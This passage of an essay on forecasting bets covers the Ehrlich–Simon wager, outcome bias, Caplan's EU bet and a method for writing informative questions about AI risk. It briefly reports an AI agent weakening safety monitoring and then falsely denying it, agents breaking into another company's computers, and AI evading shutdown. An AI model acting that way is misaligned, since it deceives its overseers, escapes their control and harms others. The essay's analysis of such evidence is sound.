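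Another question requires a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. ABC News reported in October that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. That looks like deception, but it lacks the cost that the question requires. The questions about mass deaths and about people losing access to voting or money describe far worse events than any of these.

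The year's mathematical results are much closer to what the participants had in mind when they forecast whether AI would solve novel problems. Based on what they said in 2023, those results should barely affect their fear of catastrophe and make the concerned group slightly less worried. They might answer differently now that they have seen how fast the results came.

It is still mostly unknown whether people will update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Tetlock's earlier experts moved much less than their own estimates implied, but people can also move more than they expected. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who considered the combinations of warning signs roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Most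 of the questions they had answered would have moved the group less than that. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have been reacting to the news, or to the exercise of thinking the scenarios through.

If METR reports that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic should become about ten times as worried. In 2023, a sceptic with the pseudonym James gave two reasons why that might be too much. The abilities might exist "only barely", and the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Because James wrote these down before any such finding, they would be much better reasons for not updating than any a sceptic thought of afterwards.

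## How resolved bets are reported and remembered

The people in those studies said in advance what each result would mean to them. But the public usually hears about a bet only after it is over, often from a writer who already has a low opinion of the loser.

Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, more than 35 years after he paid Julian Simon for winning their bet on metal prices. According to Legal Planet, virtually every article and obituary about him discussed the bet. The writers agreed that Simon had won but drew very different conclusions from the result.

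### The metals bet after Ehrlich's death

Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) lists Ehrlich's bet with Simon among the failed forecasts of a man who was "never right but never in doubt". Timothy Carney, in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, writes that Simon "easily won" and draws the lesson that Ehrlich saw people as stomachs, while Simon saw that they also have minds and hands. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* in Nature (2026) mentions the bet as a sign that Ehrlich "was not good at mathematics".

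The prices of five metals can't show any of this. Ehrlich lost because he misjudged where prices would go, not because he was bad at arithmetic. Carney's lesson is closer to what the two men were arguing about, but Simon would have lost the same bet in many other decades, and human nature didn't change from one decade to the next. Kovarik (2026) is more careful in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, noting that Ehrlich would have preferred to bet on the environment and that metal prices "may not have been a good proxy" for the dispute.

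Some writers also overstated Simon's win. The basket's price fell by about 36% after inflation, but Reason puts the fall at more than 50%, and Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* (2026) puts it at more than 40%. The Examiner article adds that Simon would still win today, but gives no prices. In Marketplace's *Scarcity vs. innovation*, a 2025 public radio segment, a commentator said that all five metals had become cheaper even before adjusting for inflation, but the unadjusted prices of copper and nickel had risen.

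The best case against Ehrlich rests on his forecast of mass starvation rather than on the bet he lost. In 1968 he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve within about a decade. Reason reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries instead fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024, and that the world's death rate fell by a third. These figures bear directly on his prediction and would count against it just as much if he had won the bet.

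Reporting can also be too kind to the loser of a bet. The second Washington Examiner column objects to the New York Times calling Ehrlich's predictions "premature". The objection is fair, because the word suggests that the famines he expected in the 1970s are still coming.

A headline can leave out a qualification that the writer was careful to make. The magazine Spiked ran Desrochers's article *The Simon-Ehrlich wager 25 years on* under the claim that the bet had shown that "Malthusians are always wrong". (Malthusians think that a growing population will outrun its resources.) In the article, Desrochers admits that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

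Luck partly determines which bets people remember. In 2025 the economist David Henderson, who was writing a biography of Simon for the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, said on Econlib that the bet was based on the two men's "underlying views of the world". He also mentioned that he had offered Paul Krugman a version of it in 1997, but Krugman never replied. A reader pointed out that Henderson would have "gotten crushed" over the next ten years, when many commodity prices soared. Henderson answered that the result would have depended on what Krugman chose, but that the reader was probably right if oil had been included. If Krugman had accepted and won, economists might now argue that one decade of prices proves very little.

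### Judging a decision by its outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short cases about medical decisions. In one, a man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student saw the case once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one.

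Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it ended well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case.

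| Study | Who chose the operation | Rating after success | Rating after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Most people in the larger study saw nothing wrong with letting the outcome affect their rating. Only 44 said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the patient lived.

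Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint that the decision was bad. Someone who knows only that Ehrlich lost a bet is right to think a little less of his judgment. A bet's result can also be evidence about the view behind it, with a strength set by the likelihood ratio. The bias is any weight people give the result beyond what these two inferences justify. Neither experiment involved bets, so we don't know how much extra weight people give the result when they read about a bet.

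The press judges forecasts this way. The betting site Betfair gave Remain an 88% chance shortly before the polls closed in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Leave won, and Slade (2016) wrote in Reason the day after the vote that "the bookies were wrong." They may have been, but an outcome with an 88% chance should fail to happen about one time in eight.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a related habit called attribute substitution, in which people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone who looks up who won the metals bet can easily feel that they have also learned who understood natural resources better, which takes much more work to find out.

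### The EU bet that Caplan won by a month

In his book *America Alone*, the columnist Mark Steyn mentioned a US government forecast that the European Union would collapse by 2020, and called it "rather cautious". Bryan Caplan found this absurd and offered to bet $100 at even money. According to Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), Steyn would win if any member country with more than 10 million people "officially withdraws" before 1 January 2020. Steyn and Henderson both accepted.

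After Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, Steyn declared victory. Caplan wrote on Econlib that Steyn would probably win, and promised to pay as soon as Parliament voted for unilateral exit. By November he was promising on Econlib to pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before". Parliament voted in early 2017 to start the process of leaving, which arguably met the condition Caplan had described in June. But the written terms required an official withdrawal, and Britain was still a member when the deadline passed, so Caplan won the twelve-year bet. Britain left a month later, on 31 January 2020 (Gabb, 2020, *A Brief Word on Brexit*).

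Caplan admitted that he "clearly got lucky", and said that Steyn's original claim was nowhere near true, since the EU had not collapsed. He was right on both points. The bet was about whether one large country would leave, which was much more likely than a collapse. If Britain had left a month earlier, Steyn would have won the money, but his prediction of a collapse would still have been wrong.

Caplan's readers argued about the spirit of the bet. One called it a draw, because the EU's second-largest economy was leaving just after the deadline. Another replied that it couldn't be a draw if the question was whether the EU would collapse. They could both be right, because the first was thinking of the event specified in the bet's terms and the second of the claim in the book.

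A few days after the deadline, Steyn conceded that Caplan had won the money "fair and square", in remarks that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Steyn said he had naively assumed the bet was about whether voters would turn against the EU, whereas Caplan had foreseen how many obstacles would delay an exit. Steyn blamed those obstacles on elites who were defying the voters, so losing the bet gave him a new argument for something he already believed. Caplan praised the concession because Steyn never claimed that he had really won or that the bet proved nothing.

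### The case for public betting

In 2012 Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the New York Times, offered to bet on his forecast, and the newspaper's public editor objected. The economist Alex Tabarrok thought the newspaper should instead require its pundits to bet. In *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), he argued that a bet costs people who don't mean what they say more than it costs people who do.

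Suppose a pundit says a candidate has a 90% chance of winning but privately thinks the chance is 60%. At his announced odds, a ticket that pays $100 if the candidate wins costs $90. If he has to buy one, he expects to lose $30. A pundit who believes the 90% figure expects to break even.

Tabarrok suggested betting part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side, which Silver would learn only after the election, so he would have no reason to hope for either result. But the random choice would remove most of the tax. The dishonest pundit would expect to lose $30 if he had to buy the ticket and to gain $30 if he had to sell it, so on average exaggerating would cost him nothing. The tax works when an opponent who suspects the exaggeration can choose a side, because he will always make the pundit buy.

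Bets also force people to be precise. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok quotes the economist Adam Ozimek, who complains that bloggers often convey an attitude towards a position without criticizing anything specific about it. Bloggers can't do this when they have to agree on the terms of a bet. Written terms also make it harder to change a prediction afterwards. Without the words "officially withdraws", Caplan and Steyn could both have kept claiming victory for years.

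Robin Hanson has argued that betting also helps people whom the public ignores. Simon couldn't compete for attention with Ehrlich, a best-selling author, until he challenged him to a bet. Desrochers likewise calls Simon's offer a clever way to publicise a view that most environmentally minded academics then shunned.

Caplan wants betting to become a norm that separates serious thinkers from people who exaggerate and then claim that events have proved them right, but he doesn't think one bet can do this. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the worse player may win, and a long betting record to a player's ranking. He also promised on Econlib (2013) never to shame an opponent who loses, because a losing bettor has "far more honor" than people who only talk. Few people who wrote about Ehrlich in 2026 followed that rule.

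### The case against it

Tyler Cowen worries that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when others criticise them constructively. This answers part of the worry, but someone can have a good idea long before they can name an event and a date that would test it, and a betting norm would make that person look evasive.

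Cowen also thinks the reward from small bets is mostly pride, much as it is with loyalty to a sports team. Caplan's experience supports this. He had only $100 at stake with Steyn, but says he spent far too much time in the last two years worrying about his perfect record. Pride can usefully make people care about a small bet, but it can also discourage them from taking bets they should take. One reader told Caplan that 50 wins and 10 losses would be a much better record than 20 wins and no losses.

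The Econlib post on Caplan's 20–0 record calls it extraordinary, because the odds against calling 20 coin tosses correctly are more than a million to one. But another reader noticed that Caplan tends to bet on the status quo and still gets even odds. If he had a 95% chance of winning each bet, and the bets were independent, he would win all 20 about 36% of the time. His record shows that he is very good at spotting overconfident people, but it is weaker evidence that he understands Europe, unemployment or AI better than people who never bet with him.

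The people who bet are also an unrepresentative sample. Caplan complained in a tweet reproduced on Econlib (2013) that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth". Well-known people have other reasons to refuse. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, says that he often gets belligerent challenges to his claims, and that Cowen, with more than 20 times as many Twitter followers, must find them exhausting. Some people who do bet aren't expressing a belief. The economist Noah Smith once arranged bets with two people who each thought he was an idiot so that he couldn't lose either bet.

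The most serious objection is that bettors' reputations can suffer because they were precise. The economist Robert Murphy predicted 10% inflation and lost a bet with Caplan over it. Geloso (2016), in *Was Murphy Foolish to Take Caplan’s Bet?*, points out that the prediction was defensible because central banks were creating a lot of money, and that others also expected high inflation. Those who never gave a figure had no such bet to lose. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, gives Ehrlich credit for being "remarkably specific", but few of his other critics do.

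### Harms that better reporting could prevent

Some of these harms would remain even if journalists reported every bet perfectly. Bettors would still bet on what a judge can measure, such as metal prices instead of environmental damage, or one country's exit instead of the collapse of the EU. Many people would refuse to bet, and some bettors would care more about their record than about the question.

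Reporters exaggerated the price falls and passed judgment on Ehrlich's character and arithmetic, though nothing in the terms of the metals bet implied either. A reporter can avoid most of this by giving the terms and the margin along with the winner. For the EU bet, one sentence is enough: Caplan won because Britain left a month after the deadline, and the EU did not collapse as Steyn had predicted.

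Betting and reporting both help punish forecasters who make precise predictions and lose. A bet leaves a record that critics can use for decades, while vague forecasts are easy to forget. Reporters could correct for this by asking who else made the same prediction without betting on it. If they ridicule only the person who named a date, other forecasters have a good reason not to name one.

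## What the cases share, and how to write a question that separates two views

A reader who knows a bet's terms and margin can tell who won and how narrowly. To judge what the result shows about a broad view, the reader also needs to know how likely each side had thought that result was, and which assumptions connected the view to the event they bet on.

| Bet | Broad claim | What they bet on | Probabilities | Weakest linking assumption | What the result shows or could show |
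|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metals, 1980 | Population growth is exhausting resources | Whether five metals would cost more by 1990 | Neither side gave any | Prices in 1980 were normal | Some evidence against severe scarcity arriving soon |
| Rematch, 1995 (refused) | Environmental damage will harm people | Whether 15 trends would worsen by 2004 | Neither side gave any | The damage would soon reduce welfare | Very little, since both views predicted most of the trends |
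| Oil, 2005 | World oil production is about to decline | Whether oil would average $200 in 2010 | Simmons at least 50%, from the stakes | A decline would triple the price within five years | At least about one bit against an imminent tripling |
| Olympiad, 2022 | AI takeoff will be abrupt | Whether AI would win gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky at least 16%, Christiano 8% | The forecasts followed from the views | At least one bit in favor of Yudkowsky's forecast, but much less on takeoff |
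| Seven milestones, 2022 | AI may be extremely dangerous within years | Whether AI would reach two of seven by 2026 | At least 50% for each side's own win, from the stakes | Only nearly dangerous AI would reach them | Mostly that the milestones were too easy |
| Ten tasks, 2024 | AI is progressing very fast | Whether AI can do eight of ten by the end of 2027 | Brundage at least 91%, from the stakes | Fast progress would include prize-level work | More from the score than from the winner |
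| AI crash | AI companies are overspending | Whether their revenue would collapse by the end of 2026 | Remmelt 25%, Marcus 4% | A crash in investment would also hit revenue | About a third of a bit against a crash, if revenue holds up |
| Growth, 2026 | AI will soon cause explosive growth | Whether US output per person will rise 15% in a year by 2033 | At least 20% against at most 20%, from the stakes | New abilities quickly raise output | Strong evidence if growth comes, weak evidence if it doesn't |
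| Extinction, 2017 | AI will soon kill everyone | Whether anyone will be alive on the Earth's surface in 2030 | The stakes reveal almost nothing | Extinction would come before 2030 | Survival counts only against a confident, early date |

Both sides stated their probabilities in only two of these nine bets, the ones on the Olympiad and the AI crash. For the others, we have to infer probabilities from the stakes, which at best set a limit on them, or assume some for illustration. This is the easiest fault to fix, since the two sides only have to write down their probabilities.

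The bettors also needed assumptions to get from their views to their predictions, and hardly any wrote those assumptions down. Christiano came closest, by recording what a gold medal would and wouldn't change his mind about.

### Why the bets fell short

The bets have different faults, which need different remedies. Metal prices fluctuate so much that ten years of data are weak evidence about a slow trend, so a longer bet would have helped. More time would have helped the bet on an AI crash less, because revenue was the wrong proxy for the collapse in investment that Remmelt expected.

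In the 1995 rematch, both sides should have expected many of the same results, such as more carbon dioxide. A longer bet would have separated their views even less, because noise matters less over time and both sides would have been even surer of the same results.

The judges of the ten-task bet could make up for its single threshold by publishing the score. In a bet on extinction, paying the pessimist in advance gives him money he can use, but it turns the bet into a loan, so his acceptance reveals little about what he believes.

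Fixing one fault in a bet question can cause another. Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a question that would resolve soon, and the one they found had little to do with their disagreement about takeoff.

### A procedure for two people who disagree

Suppose a concerned person thinks advanced AI will probably escape human control, and a sceptic thinks it probably won't. They want a question whose answer would help a bystander choose between their views.

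1. Each side states its view and the steps from that view to a prediction. The concerned person might write that training will give AI systems aims their developers didn't intend, that some systems will act on those aims after release, and that outside evaluators will notice and say so. The sceptic can then point to the step they doubt.

2. Both sides give probabilities for the event before anyone fixes the wording. Otherwise they may spend weeks on a definition and then discover that they agree. Each side should say how likely the event is if its own view is right, and how likely it is if the rival view is right. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives the example of the agreement with Iran over its nuclear programme: how likely is each later event if the agreement's critics are right, and how likely if they are wrong? Both sides should repeat their forecasts once the wording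 is final, because a large change means that the wording has altered the question.

3. They drop any question to which the two views give similar answers. The next part of this section shows how to measure this.

4. They agree on the linking assumptions and on what would void the bet. If evaluators never get access to the systems, their silence is not evidence of safety, so the bet should be off. A growth bet needs a longer list. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists mention trade wars, an ageing population, shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants. The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* deal well with problems of measurement. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the third official estimate decides, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. But the terms have no clause for a war that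 holds growth down.

5. They choose a horizon long enough for the trend to exceed the noise. If a price follows a random walk with a yearly trend μ and volatility σ, the trend catches up with a typical random change after (σ/μ)² years. At 15% volatility, this takes nine years for a trend of 5% a year and 225 years for a trend of 1%. Temperature is easier to bet on, because one year's fluctuation doesn't add to the next in the same way. Warming of 0.02°C a year matches a typical fluctuation of 0.13°C in six and a half years, and comparing averages of several years reduces the noise further.

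6. They prefer a graded outcome to a single threshold. With the optimistic and sceptical probabilities used earlier for the ten-task bet, a bystander who starts at even odds can expect 0.42 bits of evidence from learning who won and 0.84 bits from learning how many tasks AI could do. The score is twice as informative and costs the judges nothing extra.

7. They write down how each result will change their views, and check that the numbers are possible. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, the chance of a warning sign at 50% and the risk after that sign at 30% has made a mistake, because the sign and the catastrophe would then occur together 15% of the time. McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters in their study often made this mistake at first. It can be a useful one to notice. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes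 someone who starts at 10%, thinks through one related event, and finds that their answers imply 13%.

8. They use several questions and allow for the correlation between them.

9. They publish what the bet does not test. A bet on growth, for instance, should come with a sentence saying that fast growth would not show whether AI was under control.

### Three questions about losing control

The expected information of a question is how much its answer should reduce someone's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for choosing experiments. This measure is calculated the same way as the value of information in the two studies of AI risk, except that here the uncertainty is about which of two views is right.

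For a bystander at even odds,

expected information = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where p and q are the probabilities that the two views give to a yes. H(x) is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event with probability x:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical | If yes, odds favor | If no, odds favor | Expected information |
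|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a certain benchmark | 95% | 90% | Concerned, 1.06 to 1 | Sceptical, 2 to 1 | 0.007 bits |
| The economy grows 15% in a year | 25% | 5% | Concerned, 5 to 1 | Sceptical, 1.3 to 1 | 0.061 bits |
| Outside evaluators document a specified dangerous behaviour in deployed systems | 60% | 15% | Concerned, 4 to 1 | Sceptical, 2.1 to 1 | 0.164 bits |

In the last row, a bystander who gives the two views even odds has one bit of uncertainty about which is right, and should put the chance of a yes at 37.5%, the average of 60% and 15%. A yes would raise their confidence in the concerned view to 80%, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty, while a no would lower it to 32%, leaving 0.90 bits. The average left over is 0.836 bits, so the question should remove 0.164 bits on average.

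The question about evaluators is worth about 25 times as much as the one about the benchmark, though the benchmark would probably get more headlines. It is also worth more than the growth question, even though 15% growth would be the stronger evidence if it happened. The bystander gives such growth only a 15% chance and would learn little if it didn't happen.

You can do this calculation without knowing which view is right. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (Namjoo, 2024) recommends the measure for planned scientific experiments partly for this reason.

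The growth figures happen to match some real forecasts. Asterisk reports that in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 5%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the experts' median was still 25%, but the superforecasters' had dropped to 2.5%. This wider gap raised the question's expected information from 0.061 to 0.088 bits, though the answer may not be known until 2100.

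That question would show which group understood growth better, not whether AI will escape control. People who worry about control may expect more from AI in general, so the second step asks each side for two probabilities, one if AI is going to escape control and one if it isn't. Suppose the concerned person gives the evaluators' finding a 60% chance in the first case and 40% in the second. The question would then provide only 0.029 bits of information, because most of the gap between 60% and the sceptic's 15% came from some other disagreement.

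Whether the two sides would bet in opposite directions is a poor guide to how well a question separates their views. If one side gives an event a 51% chance and the other 49%, they would bet against each other at even money, but the bystander can expect only about 0.0003 bits of information from the outcome. If they give it 45% and 5%, both would bet against it at even money, but the bystander can expect 0.17 bits.

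Psychologists have made the same mistake. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) examines a well-known experiment by Medin and Schaffer on how people sort objects into categories. Medin and Schaffer looked for an object that people would put in category A according to one theory and in category B according to the other. They found one, but the predicted difference was small, and the remaining objects hardly separated the theories. With one participant, the experiment was expected to yield about 0.04 bits of information. The best of 933 possible experiments was expected to yield about 0.12 bits, because every object in it contributed some information.

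The best question also changes as people learn. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which studies how AI systems choose scientific experiments, describes a method that rescores every available test after each result. For someone already 90% sure of the concerned view, the question about evaluators is worth 0.056 bits instead of 0.164. Similarly, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, both sides would probably expect more such incidents, so a new question should specify behaviour that nobody has yet documented.

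### When the questions overlap

If the answers to the three questions above were independent once we knew which view was right, all three together would provide 0.218 bits of information. That is slightly less than the sum of what they would provide separately, because each answer leaves less uncertainty for the others to remove.

Real questions usually overlap more than that. Suppose two groups of evaluators look for the same dangerous behaviour. Each has a 60% chance of reporting it if the concerned view is right and a 15% chance if the sceptical view is right. The second group might run its own tests or rely partly or wholly on the first group's findings.

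| How the second report relates to the first | Expected information from both | Odds for the concerned view if both say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.295 bits | 16 to 1 |
| Repeats it half the time, otherwise independent | 0.212 bits | 5.6 to 1 |
| Always repeats it | 0.164 bits | 4 to 1 |

A bystander who assumes the reports are independent will be 94% sure of the concerned view after two positive ones, but should be only 80% sure if the second group just repeated the first. The same error is easy to make with several AI bets that all depend on how fast companies add computing power.

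People can also disagree about whether two questions overlap. *The promise of conditional forecasting* imagines Arjun, who explains a government's response to two crises by one idea, "institutional competence", and Bernice, who thinks about each crisis separately. Once Arjun knows the first answer, he learns almost nothing from the second, but Bernice needs both. They should therefore say how they expect the answers to be correlated, as well as how likely each one is.

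Some people try to save effort by joining two events into one question. Specialists often did this in the interviews run by McCaslin and colleagues, and eight of the 25 resulting questions about alignment joined two subjects with "and". A yes to such a question is strong evidence but rare. If we ask whether there will be both 15% growth and a report of dangerous behaviour, a yes favors the concerned view by 20 to 1, but the question is worth only 0.061 bits. Asked separately, the two questions would together be worth 0.213 bits, assuming independence. If the answer to the joint question is no, we also can't tell which part failed. DeBoer's bet would have had the same fault, since someone who heard that he had lost wouldn't know which of his 17 conditions had failed.

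### Tetlock's question clusters

A single question can rarely settle a large disagreement, so Tetlock proposed asking many small ones. Someone who wants to know whether China is becoming more aggressive could ask about clashes around disputed islands, fishing rights, sales of drones and defence spending. Each answer is weak evidence, but together they should favor one view or the other. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* calls this Bayesian question clustering, and says that the questions should be individually informative and also diverse as a set, to limit overlap.

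Tetlock soon became interested in applying the idea to AI. In *Tetlock wants suggestions for strong AI signposts*, Muehlhauser (2016) passed on Tetlock's request for events that would show whether very capable AI was approaching. A small cluster on AI risk has been open to the public on Metaculus since 2024, when McCaslin and colleagues posted it. Forecasters estimate how likely AI is to reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, how likely each of four earlier events is, and how each event would change the first forecast.

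In Tetlock's most ambitious version, two rival camps each write ten or twenty questions that they expect to answer better than their opponents. A camp wins outright if, in Tetlock's words, "you not only answer your questions better, you answer my questions better". This is a much better contest than a single bet because neither side can win by choosing only questions that suit it, and it exposes a camp that does well only on its own questions. But Tetlock was pessimistic about getting famous people to take part, because their followers already expect them to win and the best they can hope for is to break even.

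The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that China might clash with a neighbour for local reasons, and that several such clashes wouldn't necessarily mean it would be more aggressive on a larger issue. Tetlock agreed, but thought the clashes could still shift the probabilities.

They are both right, but it is hard to decide how far the probabilities should shift. *Two directions* treats this as an unsolved problem. One answer is to ask each side about every combination of results, as McCaslin and colleagues did with four questions. This accounts for both overlap and Levi's worry, because people can say that three clashes together mean hardly more than one. But four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, so people can do this only for small clusters. Larger clusters require a model of how the events are connected, and the two sides may disagree about that too.

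A question must also not contain the conclusion it is meant to test. *The promise of conditional forecasting* would ban any question that shares its criteria with the main question. "Will an AI escape human control and cause $1 billion of damage?" would be very informative about whether AI can escape control, but only because a yes answer already requires an escape.

### The best questions are often hard to judge

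The most informative questions are often the hardest to settle. One specialist told McCaslin and colleagues to watch for AI that makes plans and understands its own strategic position. Nobody has a simple test for that, so the staff asked instead whether Joe Carlsmith, who had defined this kind of AI, would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% sure it existed. That question can be settled clearly, but the result depends on one person's opinion.

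The question that the concerned experts found most informative had the same problem. It asked whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070, and settling it would require surveying experts on whether AI was aligned. It removed 14.7% of the concerned experts' uncertainty on average, while the question about the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which has elaborate judging rules, removed only about a hundredth as much.

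This objection is serious, but a better question often helps more than imperfect judging hurts. Suppose the judge of the question about dangerous behaviour makes random mistakes.

| How often the judge is wrong | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.164 bits |
| One time in ten | 0.100 bits |
| One time in five | 0.055 bits |

Even if the judge is wrong one time in five, the question is still about eight times as informative as the perfectly judged benchmark. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are random, and real ones may not be. A judge who shares one side's view of AI may see dangerous behaviour more or less readily than others do. The loser may then reject the ruling, leaving the disagreement between the two bettors unresolved.

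Carefully written terms can make a question easier to judge. "AI takes power away from ordinary people" sounds impossible to judge, but McCaslin and colleagues turned it into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Some questions are both informative and easy to judge. The one about revenue from deep learning, for example, can be judged from accounts alone.

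For claims that can't be treated this way, Tetlock describes an idea from Drazen Prelec, an MIT researcher who worked with him, which is to ask people to predict what a panel of experts will conclude. If the panel decided by majority, nobody would need to define "more aggressive". In an argument about AI, it would be sensible for each side to name some of the panel's members, and for the panel to rule without knowing who had bet on what.

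All this takes work, and McCaslin and colleagues now recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. AI may be able to do some of this work. At a forecasting conference in 2023, participants rated questions without knowing who had written them, and on average they found those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those from people in the room. The contest was very small, but today's models are far more capable.

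### A checklist for a resolved bet

Few of the bets that people argue about will have followed this procedure. A reader or journalist who comes across one after it has resolved can still ask:

- What did the terms require, and how close was the result?
- What probability did each side give beforehand? If they gave none, what limit do the stakes set?
- How surprising was the result on the loser's broad view, and how surprising on the winner's?
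- Which assumption connected the view to the event, and did it hold?
- Would a different start date, deadline or threshold have changed the winner?
- Did the loser say in advance what this result would mean, or only afterwards?
- Do other bets or forecasts point the same way, and do they depend on the same assumption?
- Which part of the original disagreement did the bet leave out?
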